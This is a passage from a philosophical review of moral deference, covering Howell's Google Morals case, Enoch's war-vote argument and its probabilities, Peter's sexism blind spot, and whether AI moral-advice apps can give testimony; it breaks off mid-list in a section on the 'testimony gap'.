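Howell concludes that the problem is in Gary's character, not his actions. He uses the philosopher Julia Annas's roughly Aristotelian account of character, which describes a virtue as a lasting and reliable feature of the whole person. Generous people give when they should, want to do so, are glad afterwards, and have beliefs about when giving is appropriate. Each of these strengthens the others. Someone who gives regularly but feels a pang of loss each time does what a generous person does without being generous. Howell calls the fit between a person's actions, desires, feelings and beliefs subjective integration.

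Google Morals can give Gary a moral belief, but not the rest of good character. His need to ask may show that something was missing from his character before he opened the app. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably isn't bothered by it, whereas someone who doesn't know the way from New York to Boston merely lacks information.

Someone can learn the right answer from Google Morals and still lack the feelings and virtues that go with it. Howell compares this with hearing from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. A listener can believe the expert and still be bored, and even if he learned to recognise the marks of a great opera, he would make a poor critic. In the same way, a psychopath could learn from Google Morals that causing suffering is wrong, and even become good at preventing it, while feeling nothing. When Gary acts well, his action reflects his wish to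 get moral questions right. That wish is a virtue, but his action doesn't reflect kindness or honesty.

The new belief may also be unconnected to his other beliefs. A referee for the journal gave Howell the example of someone who accepts from Google Morals that infanticide among Arctic peoples is less wrong than infanticide elsewhere. Howell replies that this person doesn't know whether the reason is that those parents faced desperate conditions or that their children matter less. Either reason would fit the verdict, but only a racist would accept the second. People usually improve their moral views by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. A user who cannot see the reasons for a verdict will notice if it directly contradicts something he believes, but he will miss subtler conflicts. He may come to praise and blame people in ways that seem random, which makes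 him hard to trust.

This account gives a plausible ranking of the characters. Urkel has no feelings behind his beliefs, and Sam accepted a whole theory regardless of how particular cases strike him. Alastair is sometimes wrong, but his feelings and judgments agree. Ursula has the natural goodness that Aristotle thought some people have without understanding, but she would need understanding to be completely virtuous. Howell therefore still treats understanding as part of good character. He also explains why virtue is more than a skill. A tennis champion who would rather go shopping is no worse at tennis, but a person who would rather go shopping than save a drowning child is not virtuous, however skilled she is at rescuing people.

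The same account covers deference to one's own past self. The amnesiac's old belief about abortion belonged with feelings and reasons he no longer has, so if he readopts it, it will be isolated. Howell says much the same about deferring to one's future self. A woman who learned that she would one day oppose abortion could expect her present view to stop fitting her character eventually, but she would have no reason to think the new view would fit it today. An app that stored a user's moral opinions and repeated them to her years later would raise the same difficulty.

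### Can the rest of the character catch up?

Hills agrees that complete virtue requires integration but doubts that this is a reason to turn down reliable testimony. Someone told by a trustworthy person that helping the needy is right may well want to help, and the claim may fit easily with her other beliefs. People who judge for themselves don't always do better. A man can "just see" that he should help the needy and not care very much, or just see that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to his other moral views. Hills suggests that trusting a reliable source could be a first step, with integration coming later.

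Howell can answer that, by his definition, Gary is no longer deferring once he has integrated what the app told him. But this makes it close to true by definition that beliefs held by deference are poorly integrated, and Howell would be conceding most of what Hills wants. If Gary asks about charity tonight and gradually integrates the answer over the next few months, nothing is wrong with him at the end. How often that would happen remains open. Howell suspects that being told things plays a smaller part in moral development than it seems to, since parents shape their children mainly by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and Google Morals does neither.

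Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, objects that the characters had their faults before they used the app. Urkel had no intuitions, and Gary already distrusted his own. If Covaci bakes a terrible cake, she says, that shows she is a terrible baker, not that anything is wrong with baking. Ordinary people who ask for moral advice usually do so because they care about acting well, and they would try to connect the answer with what they already think. This is a fair criticism of Urkel's case but a less convincing one of Gary's, because using the app could deepen his distrust of himself.

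Covaci's own explanation would cover that possibility. She thinks repeated deference is what matters. Each time people defer on a question, they miss a chance to deliberate about it, and if they do this often enough, they neither use nor develop their ability to deliberate. This would be true even if every answer were correct, and Covaci need not claim that any single answer damages anyone's character. Her explanation also fits an app that people carry everywhere better than it fits Eleanor's one conversation with her friend.

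Fileva objects on different grounds that a way of forming beliefs can fall short of the ideal without being inappropriate. In Jonathan Haidt's experiments on "moral dumbfounding", people stuck to moral judgments for which they could give no good reasons. A wise person would not judge like that, but most people accept that others may go by their gut feelings. Howell therefore has to explain why consulting the app is worse. He can say that gut feelings at least come from the person's own character, as Ursula's do, but then his argument depends more on whose belief it is and less on how virtuous the person is.

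### Being true to yourself

In *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, Mogensen (2015) criticises earlier accounts and proposes instead that moral deference conflicts with the ideal of authenticity, familiar from advice such as "be true to yourself". On Covaci's reading, a person is authentic when her actions express her own beliefs, feelings and values, and moral values are especially central to who she is. When Gary acts on an answer from Google Morals, his action expresses the app's values instead of his own. This account is close to Howell's but differs in that a person can be authentic without being good.

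Authenticity may also matter to other people. Covaci describes a city where everyone consults a highly reliable Google Morals before deciding how to treat others. People there are fair and kind, and the city is safer than any other. But a resident might feel that she never really dealt with her neighbours. Covaci reports Skarsaune's view that in close relationships, when little is at stake, people would rather have a friend's own response than a more reliable one reached by deferring.

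Brick tested whether ordinary people see deference this way. In the first study, 451 people in the United States each read one of two versions of the Eleanor story. Eleanor becomes a vegetarian in both versions, either because she believes her friend or because she thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion. On a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, participants' feelings about her averaged 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought for herself. Their agreement that she was being true to herself averaged 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she thought for herself. After adjusting for participants' own views about eating meat, these authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about three quarters of the difference in feelings.

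A second study, with about 900 participants and seven-point scales (midpoint 4), added two versions in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat well and her friend recommends a searing pan.

| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | "Eleanor is being true to herself" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes her friend that eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Thinks it through and agrees that eating meat is wrong | 4.81 | 5.09 |
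| Believes her friend about the searing pan | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Looks into it and agrees about the searing pan | 4.94 | 5.60 |

Participants thought Eleanor less authentic when she deferred about cooking too, but they liked her just as much. Deferring lowered their opinion of her, and brought her authenticity rating below the midpoint, only in the moral case.

The results fit Mogensen's explanation but support it less strongly than they appear to. Participants hardly condemned Eleanor for deferring about meat, since their average feeling towards her was almost exactly neutral. Eleanor also asks her friend "rather than thinking further" only in the moral story, not in the cooking one, so some participants may have rated her lower for avoiding thought, not for deferring on a moral question. The statistics also cannot show whether participants disliked her because she seemed inauthentic or whether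 the causation ran the other way.

Even if authenticity explains the unease, it may not justify it. Brick reports that Mogensen doubts the ideal can survive philosophical scrutiny, and so thinks his explanation helps optimists. Brick adds that much depends on what participants meant by being true to oneself. They may regard a person's moral outlook as the core of her identity. They may admire people who differ from the majority, though it is hard to see why anyone should want people to have different moral beliefs from one another. Or they may suspect Eleanor of passing off her friend's opinion as her own to impress people, which she could avoid by saying where the opinion came from.

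Covaci argues that people can defer authentically, for example when they openly ask for help because they care about doing right. Authenticity also seems to have little value when someone's own views are bad. In her example, Robert grew up among sexists and is trying to change. He accepts a friend's word that harassing women is wrong no matter how they dress, and repeats this to a colleague over lunch. It is hard to see how giving the colleague his own opinion would have been better. Fileva thinks that authenticity matters only once people have met their moral obligations, so it cannot explain why they should not defer systematically if that made them right more often, as it would with Google Morals. *Recovering Authenticity* (Brick 2022) defends a revised theory meant to answer worries about earlier versions. The theory also covers art, where people seem to need to see a work for themselves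 even when they consider the critics reliable.

### Does the unease count against moral facts?

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone believes or prefers. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why, if realism is true, moral deference should seem strange at all. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* puts her argument in three premises:

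1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts, since some people will be better placed than others to discover the facts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.

If the argument works, moral realism is false. Nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so. If right and wrong are matters of fact in the same way, it should be just as acceptable for him to learn from an expert that eating meat is permissible. People who think moral claims only express feelings can explain why it seems less acceptable, because on their view there is nothing for an expert to be right about. McGrath offers the argument as a puzzle, not a refutation, and favours a response of her own. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, she suggests that people who discuss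 morals want to understand why acts are right as well as find out which acts are right.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another reply. McGrath's puzzle concerns only pure moral deference, in which the adviser has no advantage in intelligence, freedom from bias or knowledge of the non-moral facts. The paper argues that such an adviser is the listener's epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to answer the question, rather than an expert. Adopting a peer's opinion wholesale would be odd on any subject. Even philosophers who think people should give way when a peer disagrees recommend only meeting halfway or suspending judgment. McGrath could object that the adviser might have a better grasp of the moral facts. The paper replies that this objection would defeat her own argument, because the objection assumes that there are moral facts.

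That last step is unconvincing. Someone arguing against realism can assume realism is true to see what follows, and if it is true, one person could see moral facts that an equally intelligent and well-informed person misses. The problem is clearer with Google Morals, because Howell stipulates that the app is reliable. It is therefore not Gary's peer, but relying on it still seems wrong.

A realist does better to reject the second premise. Howell assumed that there are objective moral truths, and attributed the unease to what deference reveals about a person's character and what it leaves undeveloped. If he is even partly right, moral deference can seem suspicious even when there are experts who tell the truth. Realism is the view that there are moral facts, and it does not imply that a good person could get all of them from an app.

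Fileva also rejects McGrath's conclusion, because she thinks people discourage moral deference in order to find the moral truth. In her view, Western societies treat finding it as a shared task for every adult, so that people can notice one another's mistakes. If everyone consulted the same app and it was wrong, few people would be left to object. That is a strong reason for caution about any real system, but it does not apply to an app that is never wrong. Fileva also worries about dignity, and gives the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. After years of trusting Lord Darlington's judgment, Stevens reflects that he cannot even say he made his own mistakes. Gary could not say so either, but following Google Morals would not lead him into any mistakes.

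## Peter, who cannot see sexism for himself: the case for deferring

Gary distrusts all his moral intuitions, but most adults judge many moral questions well and a few badly. The philosopher Karen Jones described one such adult, Peter, in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), and Wiland (1999) retells the case in a review of her paper.

Peter had lived for two years in a cooperative house that admitted new members only if everyone agreed. Several times, other members vetoed men they thought sexist. Peter was devoted to opposing sexism and racism, but he was not very good at recognising them. Sometimes his housemates could show him why something was sexist, but often he couldn't grasp their reasons, and he thought it would be irresponsible just to trust them. He came to believe that the vetoes were making the house's decisions unjust, and he moved out.

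Jones thinks Peter should have accepted the women's word that these men were sexist. Peter cares about sexism and presumably dislikes it when he notices it, so he doesn't have the fault that Howell finds in Gary. But he often fails to notice it. When he refused to defer, he was still making a moral judgment, because he was left believing that his housemates were treating the candidates unjustly. If the women were right, that belief was false.

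Peter had some evidence that the women were reliable, since he had sometimes come to agree with them after they explained. But those were probably the more obvious cases, and he needed help with the subtle ones.

### Whether Peter would be taking a moral claim on trust

Wiland doubts that Peter would have been deferring on a moral question. Someone who opposes sexism presumably thinks it wrong to treat men and women differently without some special justification. If the women had told Peter only that a candidate treated men and women differently, he could have reached the verdict from his own principle. In Howell's terms this would be empirical deference, the mildest kind. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answers that this principle is not enough, because almost all norms of social interaction differ for men and women. A man who shakes hands with men and kisses women on the cheek treats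 them differently, and Peter would still have to judge whether that was sexist, which is exactly what he finds hard.

Wiland also points out that Peter could have believed the women and left anyway, because he preferred a house that decided by majority vote. Jones replies that in the case she had in mind, Peter left only because he wanted no part in unjust decisions. If he had believed the women, he would not have thought the decisions unjust and would have stayed.

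This exchange reflects a disagreement about whether advice or testimony matters more. Wiland imagines Peter in a new house, unsure how to vote on a candidate. A housemate he trusts says that the man seemed a bit sexist, though she can't be sure, and that it would be wisest to pass him over. Peter votes no. He is trusting her about what to do, which Wiland thinks is a better description of moral trust because morality is mainly practical. Jones regards advice as a demanding kind of testimony. An adviser usually has to know a lot about someone's values and circumstances to tell them what to do, all things considered, so advice mostly suits people who are close. A near-stranger can still know enough to tell Peter that a remark was sexist. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that knows little about its user is better placed to tell him that a joke was sexist than to tell him whether to end his friendship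 with the man who told it.

### Sam, Ron and the trouble with having to ask

Sliwa draws a broader conclusion from Peter's case, that nothing is wrong with relying on moral testimony in general. She compares spotting unfairness or sexism to reading X-rays. A doctor has to see many X-rays before she can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch. Moral judgement also takes practice, and people's backgrounds give them different amounts of it. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, and a student from a minority group may be better at telling a racist joke from a merely distasteful one. Sliwa allows that people with relevant experience can still be wrong, as when a woman sees sexism where there is none. A junior doctor who asks her supervisor about difficult X-rays gets better at reading them, and Peter might likewise have learned to recognise sexism by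 accepting the women's verdicts and looking again at what the men had done. On this view, deferring can be a way of gaining the abilities that Hills values.

Sliwa then has to explain why the standard examples look so bad. Sam's phone call about the drowning child is disturbing, and so is the case of Ron, an extremist who is angry with Tamara and asks his rabbi whether he may kill her. The rabbi says he must not, and Ron believes him. Sliwa argues that these cases disturb us because Sam and Ron are ignorant of basic moral truths that any decent adult knows. Given that ignorance, they are right to ask, and they don't need to be good at choosing an adviser. Almost anyone is a better judge of killing than Ron, so he can rely on almost anyone about it, just as a severely colour-blind person can about colours.

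The same oddity appears when the question is factual. In another of Sliwa's examples, Mark thinks women are less intelligent than men. He meets plenty of clever women at college and becomes slightly less sure, so he asks a male friend, who tells him he is wrong, and Mark believes him. It is strange that Mark learns this from a friend when he already had the evidence, but nobody concludes from this that factual testimony is suspect.

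Eleanor is not ignorant in this way, since whether to eat meat is a hard question. Sliwa attributes the unease about her to controversy or, in some versions of the story, to bad motives, as when a teenage Eleanor asks only to fit in. Controversy could be a problem in Peter's case too, since thoughtful people often disagree about whether a remark was sexist. Sliwa's best answer is probably that the dispute is partly between people who have had practice at noticing sexism and people who haven't. If so, Peter has a reason to listen to the first group.

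### Alon and the vote on the war

Sliwa argues that moral deference is no worse than other deference. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that it is sometimes a duty. His argument has four steps:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise the risk that they will do wrong.
2. Sometimes a person has good reason to believe that someone else is more likely to judge a moral question correctly.
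3. If she has to act, she runs less risk of doing wrong by following the other person's judgment than by following her own.
4. So, other things being equal, she ought to follow it.

*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (Dowding, 2023) quotes at length Enoch's own example, which is about war. Enoch describes himself as an Israeli who rallies round the flag whenever fighting breaks out. For the first days or weeks he thinks the war is justified in principle, but later he becomes much more critical and feels ashamed of his initial view. His colleague Alon makes the same criticisms from the first day. Now another war begins. Enoch studies the facts and thinks his side is largely in the right, but Alon says the war is wrong. Enoch has to cast the deciding vote on funding it.

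He thinks he should believe Alon and vote against. He stipulates that he knows every non-moral fact Alon knows, so the deference is purely moral. His evidence for trusting Alon is Alon's record. If he voted by his own judgment, he would expose other people to a needless extra risk of being wronged.

A pessimist can accept the first three steps and deny that other things are equal, because a person who defers loses understanding or integrity. That reply seems weak in this example, because Enoch would be putting his own moral development ahead of the lives of people who might die in the war. The reply is more plausible when little is at stake, or when he has months to think.

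### How much deferring helps

The third step of Enoch's argument is about probabilities, and a simple example shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose the letting-agency manager gets 70 of every 100 yes-or-no moral questions right, and her AI system gets 90 right. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. On average, 100 questions divide like this:

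| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager right | 63 | 7 |
| Manager wrong | 27 | 3 |

If the manager always defers, she makes 10 errors instead of 30. She and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them, or about 79 per cent. When they agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time.

These figures assume she knows how good the AI is. Suppose instead she gives even odds to the AI being right 90 per cent of the time or only 55 per cent. Its expected accuracy is then 72.5 per cent, slightly better than her 70 per cent. She can expect to disagree with it on 41 questions in 100, and it will be right on about 53 per cent of those. Always deferring now cuts her expected errors only from 30 in 100 to 27.5, and if the AI is in fact right only 55 per cent of the time, her errors rise to 45. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether she can tell how reliable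 the AI is.

The example also doesn't distinguish disagreements in which the AI objects to an instruction from those in which she does. Suppose only 10 in every 100 instructions she considers are wrong, and that she and the 90-per-cent AI are each as accurate on wrong instructions as on right ones. When she thinks an instruction is fine and the AI objects, the AI is correct only 30 per cent of the time. When she suspects an instruction and the AI thinks it is fine, the AI is correct 97 per cent of the time. The AI is still correct in 79 per cent of all disagreements, but that average would badly mislead a manager deciding whether to believe an objection.

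She might still have good reason to act on the objection. A 30 per cent chance that a bill is unfair to a tenant is reason enough to hold it back for a day, because the delay does almost no harm. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly charging someone is usually worse than wrongly waiving a charge. The right response to an objection therefore depends on the stakes as well as on who is more likely to be right.

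Real errors are rarely independent. Always deferring to a 90-per-cent adviser leaves 10 errors in 100 however the errors overlap, but the overlap changes how reliable agreement is. If the AI goes wrong only on questions that the manager also gets wrong, the two agree on 80 questions and are right on 70 of them. Their shared answer is then correct 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent if their errors were independent. An AI that shared its user's blind spots would therefore give her less reassurance by agreeing with her than its accuracy suggests.

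The example also assumes that the manager's accuracy is fixed. If the AI gave its reasons, she might judge better than she did alone. She might also come to understand why a charge is unfair, and counting right answers leaves out the value of that understanding.

### Why deferring can still seem cold

Enoch agrees that there is something suspicious about moral deference, and he tries to explain why without giving up his argument. Moral judgments usually come with emotions, typically about the particular things that make an act wrong. Someone who opposes a war, for example, might be horrified that it is killing civilians. Philosophers call this responding to the wrong *de re*. If Enoch opposes the war only because Alon called it wrong, he responds to the wrong *de dicto*, under the description "morally wrong", and may feel little about the deaths themselves. Enoch calls a judgment like this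 "objectionably cold". But he still has a duty to vote against the war, and he would be a worse legislator if he waited until he felt the right emotions.

In *Moral Deference*, an abstract of the argument, Enoch adds that people are uneasy about opaque moral evidence in general, meaning evidence that indicates an act is wrong without revealing what is wrong with it. That would explain why learning a moral opinion from Howell's brain scanner seems no better than being told it.

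Sliwa argues in *Changing Minds and Hearts* that testimony can change how we feel. In her example, Sara has left a demanding job to look after two toddlers. By evening she is exhausted and resents her partner, John, for wanting her to listen to stories about his day, and then she feels guilty because he works so hard. A friend remarks that Sara works all day too, on childcare and housework, and that John then asks her for emotional labour as well. Sara starts to see her situation differently. Her guilt eases, and her vague resentment becomes a sense that John takes her for granted. Sliwa calls this hermeneutical advice, meaning testimony that helps someone make sense of a moral situation.

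The example is convincing, but Sara's friend gave her far more than a verdict. If the friend had said only "your arrangement is unfair", Sara might well have believed it and felt as guilty as before. So Sliwa shows that an adviser who describes a situation well can change how someone feels about it, which is compatible with Enoch's claim that a bare verdict leaves people unmoved. Sliwa also has a reply that applies to bare verdicts. She argues that testimony that cures ignorance is useful even if it doesn't change a person's feelings, just as medicine that cures a toothache is useful even if the patient also has a backache.

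### Authority to govern and authority on content

Dowding agrees that Enoch should vote against the war but denies that Alon has any special authority about what is right. He distinguishes two kinds of authority. An expert has content authority when people have reason to accept a claim, whatever it is, because the expert made it. A person or body has governance authority when people have reason to follow its decisions because they do better with someone coordinating them, even if they aren't sure it judges better than they do.

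Dowding thinks the ethics bodies that people obey have only governance authority. A university's ethics committee can stop a study because the law and the university's rules give it that power, and a researcher can comply without believing the study was wrong. Governments also set up commissions on subjects such as animal experiments, but these argue for their recommendations, and ministers remain responsible for how they act on them. Similarly, a company could let an AI system hold up suspicious invoices without asking employees to adopt the AI's moral opinions.

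Peter could have treated the women's veto as a house rule and accepted it whether or not he thought a given man was sexist. He refused because he felt he had to be able to endorse the decisions. Governance authority would have given him a reason to stay, even though it could not have made him believe the decisions were just.

Dowding argues that Enoch's only evidence for trusting Alon is that Enoch always comes to agree with him later. In trusting Alon, Enoch is therefore predicting what he himself will think once he has calmed down. He can rely on Alon's cool head without crediting him with superior moral knowledge.

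This gives Alon too little credit. People trust a weather forecaster because they later see the rain she predicted, but they rely on her to predict the weather, not their own future observations. Enoch's argument also requires only that Alon be more likely to be right, and having a cool head is one way to be. Dowding's point is stronger as a point about evidence. Enoch can check Alon's record because he eventually sees for himself that the earlier wars were wrong. In the cases where Peter could never see what the women saw, he had no such check and had to assume that they were as reliable about these subtle cases as about the ones he had come to understand.

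Dowding also rejects Sliwa's everyday examples. In one, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. Dowding thinks they are partly asking how the parents would react and partly seeking reassurance about a decision they have nearly made. But Sliwa had already addressed the first possibility by supposing that the couple know the parents would be happy to pay, but are still unsure whether it would be reasonable to ask.

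### Lewis's defence of pessimism

Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, thinks cases like the wedding do not count against pessimism once the details are clear. He considers Anna, the journalist who asks a friend what to tell her family. If Anna weighs her friend's opinion against everything else she knows, she isn't deferring. If she is short of time or cannot trust her own judgment, she may have good reason to defer, but pessimists already grant those exceptions. In the remaining version, Anna has no such excuse. She comes to believe that she ought to tell her family solely on her friend's word, and will keep believing it until something gives her a reason to stop. Lewis finds this as troubling as Eleanor's deference.

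An optimist might not find it troubling, and then the argument goes no further. But Lewis does show that the original story can't refute pessimism, because it doesn't specify how Anna uses what she hears.

Lewis also rejects attempts to explain the unease by something other than morality. He agrees that Sam and Ron are bizarre, but says pessimists are concerned only with adults who have ordinary moral sense. He doesn't think controversy explains the unease either. He suspects that nearly all moral philosophers think gambling and divorce are normally permissible, but it would still seem wrong to believe this entirely on their word. He also sees nothing troubling in reaching a view on a controversial question by following a good argument in a book. If the problem were that the adviser is only the listener's equal, it should disappear when nine equals disagree with one, because the nine together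 are more likely to be right. Lewis thinks it would still be off-putting for the one to give in.

Lewis's best example is Andy, who wants to know whether euthanasia is permissible. Andy has often heard a moral philosopher's verdicts on other questions, investigated them himself, and eventually agreed with her every time. This time he simply believes her when she says that euthanasia is generally permissible. Lewis thinks Andy gains knowledge, but that there is still something troubling about his deferring.

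Andy has almost the same reasons for trusting the philosopher as Enoch has for trusting Alon, but Enoch has to vote and Andy can take as long as he likes. Lewis and Enoch can therefore agree that Enoch should defer and that Andy should keep thinking. They disagree mainly about whether there is still a reason against deferring when deferring is right.

Peter is a harder case for Lewis. He is a normal adult with a blind spot, and it isn't clear whether a blind spot excuses deference as bias or lack of time does. If it does, the excuse covers many cases. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) thinks everyone knows people who are more reliable than they are about some part of morality. Children may defer to their parents because the parents have learned more, and this difference doesn't disappear when the children become adults. In his example, a man with a tiny flat doesn't know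 whether generosity requires him to pay for his poor cousin's hotel. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, says it doesn't and that borrowing another friend's couch would be fine. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with taking her word. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Matthew Jones (2025) goes further and asks philosophers to take seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony.

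Even if a blind spot does not excuse deference, Lewis can say that Peter should act as if the women were right without quite believing them. He distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Acceptance is under a person's control and is easier to give up than belief. Accepting the women's claim would have been enough to keep Peter in the house.

### Deferring now and thinking later

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen looks for a position between the two sides. He thinks philosophers have focused too much on how people form moral beliefs and too little on how they keep them. Nobody would mind if someone learned from a friend how far arctic foxes roam and, 20 years later, still had only the friend's word for it. But it would be disappointing if she also took the friend's word that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong, and after 20 years still had no other reason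 to believe it.

Like Fileva, Knutzen defends a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can override. He doesn't rest it on the value of understanding, because understanding is hard to achieve and some people are more likely to achieve it than others. If it were the basis, people with less education would have less reason to think for themselves, which he finds implausible. He appeals instead to four things that make moral practice go well:

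- People ought to be able to justify their actions to one another, and "my friend told me" gives a listener little to discuss.
- Communities correct bad moral norms more easily when many people think independently, as Fileva also argues.
- Moral rules bind everyone and carry serious blame, so those who live under them should know what the rules are for.
- People who defer too much get worse at working out what to do in new cases.

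None of these suffers much if someone defers once and thinks about the question afterwards, so Knutzen agrees that Peter and Enoch should defer. But he rejects the idea that people must defer whenever someone else is more likely to be right, which he thinks follows from Enoch's argument. He compares moral agents with parents. Most parents know that somebody else could raise their children better, but this is not a decisive reason to hand the children over. Morality likewise leaves people some room to make their own mistakes. Deference is clearly required only when a person has to act, the stakes are substantial, and she has good reason to think someone else is better placed to judge.

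On this view, the manager should follow her AI about whether to evict a family this week but may think for herself about whether to waive a small late fee, even though the AI is more accurate than she is by the same margin on both questions. Enoch could reply that "other things being equal" already allows for this, since the value of practicing moral judgment can outweigh a small risk. The two positions would then differ less than they seem to.

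The comparison with parents is less convincing when a mistake harms strangers. Children usually gain something from being with their own parents, even imperfect ones. If Peter had persuaded the house to trust his judgment, the women would have had to live with a sexist man and would have gained nothing from Peter's independence.

### Testimony as a reason to doubt oneself

In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a more restrictive view. On this view, it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone's word, but it can be reasonable to become less confident in a judgment, or to suspend it, because of what they say.

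The difference is in what the testimony is evidence for. Suppose two history professors, Able and Mable, have read the same books. Able thinks Richard III killed the princes in the Tower, and Mable thinks he didn't. Mable learns nothing new about Richard from Able's opinion, but it suggests that she may have misjudged the evidence they share. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. In the same way, a diner who works out her share of a bill as £17.88 should be less sure of it when the other nine diners all get £17.99. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied from one another. Similarly, Peter would have had less reason to doubt himself if one housemate had formed her opinion and the rest had adopted it.

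Like Fritz, Lee and colleagues think that most objections to moral deference don't apply when testimony merely makes someone unsure, because that person has not acquired a new moral belief. But they suspect that one restriction is specific to morality. Suppose Sally and Bertie are equally reliable judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats mostly steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues think Sally's word should carry more weight, perhaps because moral inquiry aims to get people to act well together and not merely to agree. Enoch's argument doesn't support this. If the aim is to reduce the risk of doing wrong, Bertie is as good a guide as Sally because he is equally reliable.

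It is also hard to see why revision should stop at suspended judgment. In the example, the manager disagrees with an AI that she knows is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of hers, and there is a 79 per cent chance that the AI is right. If that is a good reason to give up her own answer, it also seems a good reason to think the opposite answer more likely. Someone who wants her only to suspend judgment needs a moral reason, such as the value of working the answer out herself, because the evidence doesn't support stopping there.

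Peter moved out because he believed the vetoes were unjust, and he believed that because he could not see anything sexist about the men. If he had only half believed the women, he would have been unsure about the vetoes and would have had no reason to leave.

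## A couple asks an app whether to have a child: can a machine give moral testimony?

Peter's housemates could vouch for their claim that a man was sexist, and he could have blamed them if they were wrong. It is less clear whether a machine can vouch for a claim in this way.

Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), an essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, describes a fictional London couple, Ann and Greg, in 2027. They are in their early thirties and want a family, but they worry about the environmental harm another child would do, so they are also considering adopting or having no children. Ann remembers hearing about a moral advice app trained on a vast database of ethics articles and moral judgements. The couple type in their circumstances and moral commitments. The app tells them to have no child at all, though they had hoped for a different answer.

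The app's answer could be wrong because it overestimates the effect of one child on the climate, or gives too little weight to how much the couple want to be parents. But even a correct answer might not be testimony. If a friend had told them to have no child, they could ask her to defend what she said. If they had drawn the same words from a bag of letter tiles, nobody would have told them anything, even if the advice was right.

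Ann and Greg can defer to the app even if its answer isn't testimony. But whether the app can testify affects what they would be relying on and who would be accountable for the answer.

### What Sparrow thinks moral advice requires

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) tells a similar story about Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years in worse health. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

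Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice turns out wrong, they can tell themselves they acted sensibly. Adam can't console himself that way, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

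Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's sum for him, and only the source's reliability matters. With moral advice, it matters who is speaking. An adviser needs moral authority, which comes from the life she has led and how seriously she speaks. She has to stand behind her words, knowing that others may hold her responsible for them. Sparrow says this is why the same sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel.

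Sparrow argues that a machine has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake. It also lacks the face, body and voice that let people tell real compassion from an imitation. Since nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, Sparrow concludes that neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine can advise people as a book does, for example by explaining a moral theory.

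Møller replies that readers often judge an author to be wise from the text alone, and that a fully paralysed army veteran with a synthetic voice could still give good advice. These examples show that an adviser doesn't need an expressive face or tone of voice. But the author and the veteran have both lived a life, so Sparrow can still require that of an adviser, which is the more important part of his requirement.

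Møller's other main example is Henry, a devout man who judges questions of Christian morality superbly but is so shy that only his family know it. They mostly follow his advice, and Møller concludes that good judgement is what matters, not moral authority. But although Henry lacks a public reputation, he has spent years living by his values, and the people who trust him know him well. Møller's own list of credentials for an adviser includes relevant moral experience and freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias. The app has never had a child or decided against having one, so it could have the first credential only if other people's recorded experience were an adequate substitute.

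Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023) changes Adam's story instead. An AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is stuck, time is running out, and no living person knew his father better than Adam did. He asks Hal what he should do, given his own values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks this version does not invite moral criticism, and that Adam remains responsible for the decision.

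Adam does seem less shallow here, but that is partly because Hal is mostly telling him about himself. In Howell's terms this is derivative deference, since the values are Adam's and Hal only applies them. Ann and Greg's deference may be derivative too, because they told the app what they were committed to. Sparrow's argument is more convincing when an adviser has to tell someone what to value.

Sparrow also claims that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. But Enoch trusted Alon because of Alon's record on earlier wars, which counts against this claim.

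### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, offer a broader argument, which covers a machine's factual claims as well as its moral ones. Philosophers already speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a testimony gap comes with it:

1. Asserting a claim is an act, and whoever does it takes responsibility for justifying the claim if someone challenges it.
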